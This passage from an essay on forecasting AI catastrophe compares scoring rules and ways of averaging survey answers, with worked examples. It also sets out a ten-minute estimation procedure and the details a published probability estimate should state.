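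These methods reward agreement with the group, even when the group is wrong. On the 2022 tournament's question about AI reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, someone who said 30% would have looked worse than someone who repeated the superforecasters' 2.3%. But an AI did reach that level, so the 30% forecast has the better Brier score, 0.98 compared with 1.91.

Reciprocal scoring can also hide disagreement. A person who believes the risk is 20% but expects the other group to say 1% has an incentive to write 1%. If everyone reasons this way, their answers will be close even if their beliefs are not. Organisers can avoid this by asking people for both their own estimate and their prediction of what others will say. The Bayesian Truth Serum, a method from 2004, does this and rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, so it can favour a view that many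 people hold but few expect others to share.

The target also depends on which group forecasters have to predict. It would have been 0.38% for the tournament's superforecasters and 3% for its AI experts. Organisers should also score forecasts by the ratio of the odds instead of squared distance, because errors in small probabilities barely affect squared distance.

### What averaging does to careless answers

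A survey has to combine its answers somehow, and the method decides how much a careless answer matters. Suppose five people put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 13.2% and the median is 5%. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds:

1. Convert each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p). For example, 10% becomes 0.111.
2. Multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root, which gives 0.036.
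3. Convert back by dividing the result by one plus itself, which gives about 3.5%.

The table shows what happens if one of the five answers changes.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Without the 50% | 4.0% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 99% instead of 50% | 23.0% | 5% | 8.2% |
| One in a million instead of 0.1% | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |
| Zero instead of 0.1% | 13.2% | 5% | 0% |

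The median is less sensitive to careless extreme answers than the mean or the geometric mean. A careless high answer can greatly raise the mean. Here the 50% answer contributes 10 of the mean's 13.2 percentage points, so if that person meant "I don't know", most of the estimate comes from someone without an opinion. A single careless zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are.

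The mean is defensible when all the answers are sincere and you think each person is equally likely to have the right theory of AI. By the rules of probability, the correct figure to act on is then the mean, 13.2%. It would be wrong to dismiss the person who said 50% just because nobody else agreed.

The median is the safest summary of a large survey of people who answered quickly. As long as fewer than half of the answers are careless, the median stays within the range of the careful ones. But it doesn't reflect how high the high answers are, and if many hurried people write 5%, the median will probably be 5%.

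The geometric mean of odds suits a small group of practised forecasters who can distinguish 0.1% from 1%. In a public survey, the difference between 0.1% and one in a million may only reflect an arbitrary choice of small number. With the geometric mean, if everyone learns something that should double their odds, the combined odds double too, so the group gets the same result whether it updates before or after combining. The mean of the probabilities lacks this property.

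Tournament analysts often extremise the combined forecast as well, meaning they push it away from 50%. They reason that each person knows only part of the evidence, so the group as a whole should be more confident than its average member. In one analysis, Atanasov and Himmelstein raised the odds to the power of 1.5. Doing the same to the 3.5% above would reduce it to 0.7%. Extremising would be hard to justify for AI catastrophe, where people have mostly read the same arguments and disagree about what they imply.

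### A ten-minute procedure

Someone with only ten minutes can still avoid several known errors. The table lists steps for doing this and the evidence that each one improves estimates. Only the experiment on answer formats asked about a catastrophe, and nobody seems to have tested the steps together.

| Minutes | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write down the event, the deadline and any condition. | No experiment, but nobody can interpret the number without them. |
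| 2 | Find two comparison classes that point in different directions, and note how often the event happened in each. | Partly experimental. Randomly assigned training that taught base rates improved forecasts, but it taught other skills too. |
| 1 | Make a first estimate, as a percentage and as "1 in X". | Partly experimental. The public's extinction estimates fell sharply on a form with odds and examples, but that doesn't show that using both scales improves accuracy. |
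| 2 | Write the best reason why the estimate is too high and the best reason why it is too low. | Experimental. Writing a reason against their own answer improved people's calibration on general-knowledge questions. |
| 1 | Estimate again from scratch and average the two. | Experimental, on general-knowledge questions. |
| 2 | Check that a later deadline or a broader outcome gets at least as high a probability, and that catastrophe and no catastrophe add up to 100%. | Correlational. Coherent people forecast better, but correcting someone's numbers may not make them a better forecaster. |
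| 1 | Write down the final number, a range and the main reason. | No experiment on this step alone, but it lets others check the estimate and lets you revise it later. |

If there is time for only one step beyond defining the event, looking at comparison classes is probably the best choice. Listing reasons for and against can't help much if none of them contain facts. The two guesses in the fifth step also give a rough range for the estimate. Someone who writes 1% and then 10% has learned that their estimate is accurate to within about a factor of ten at best.

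### What a published estimate should state

A reader can judge an estimate much better if it comes with the following details:

- The event, such as extinction, permanent disempowerment or the death of at least 10% of humanity, and what counts as AI having caused it
- The deadline, the date of the estimate and any condition, such as "if someone builds machines that outperform humans at every task"
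- The time the person spent on this particular number, and whether they were recalling an earlier conclusion
- The method, including the answer scale, any examples on the form, the comparison classes and the way of combining several answers
- The range within which the person's answers usually fall, or the middle half of the answers for a group
- For a survey, how many people the organisers invited, how many answered, and which answers the organisers dropped and why

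A forecaster can report all of this in two sentences, for example: "In December 2026 I put the chance that AI kills every human by 2100 at 2%, with no conditions, and on other days I might say anything from 0.5% to 6%. I spent ten minutes on it, used two comparison classes and averaged two guesses."

Grace and colleagues' survey meets most of these standards. They published the exact wording, the response rate, how many answers they dropped, and both the mean and the median. They gave an estimated time only for the whole survey, so readers can't tell how long anyone spent on extinction. Survey software can record the time spent on each page, so future organisers could publish it with almost no extra work.
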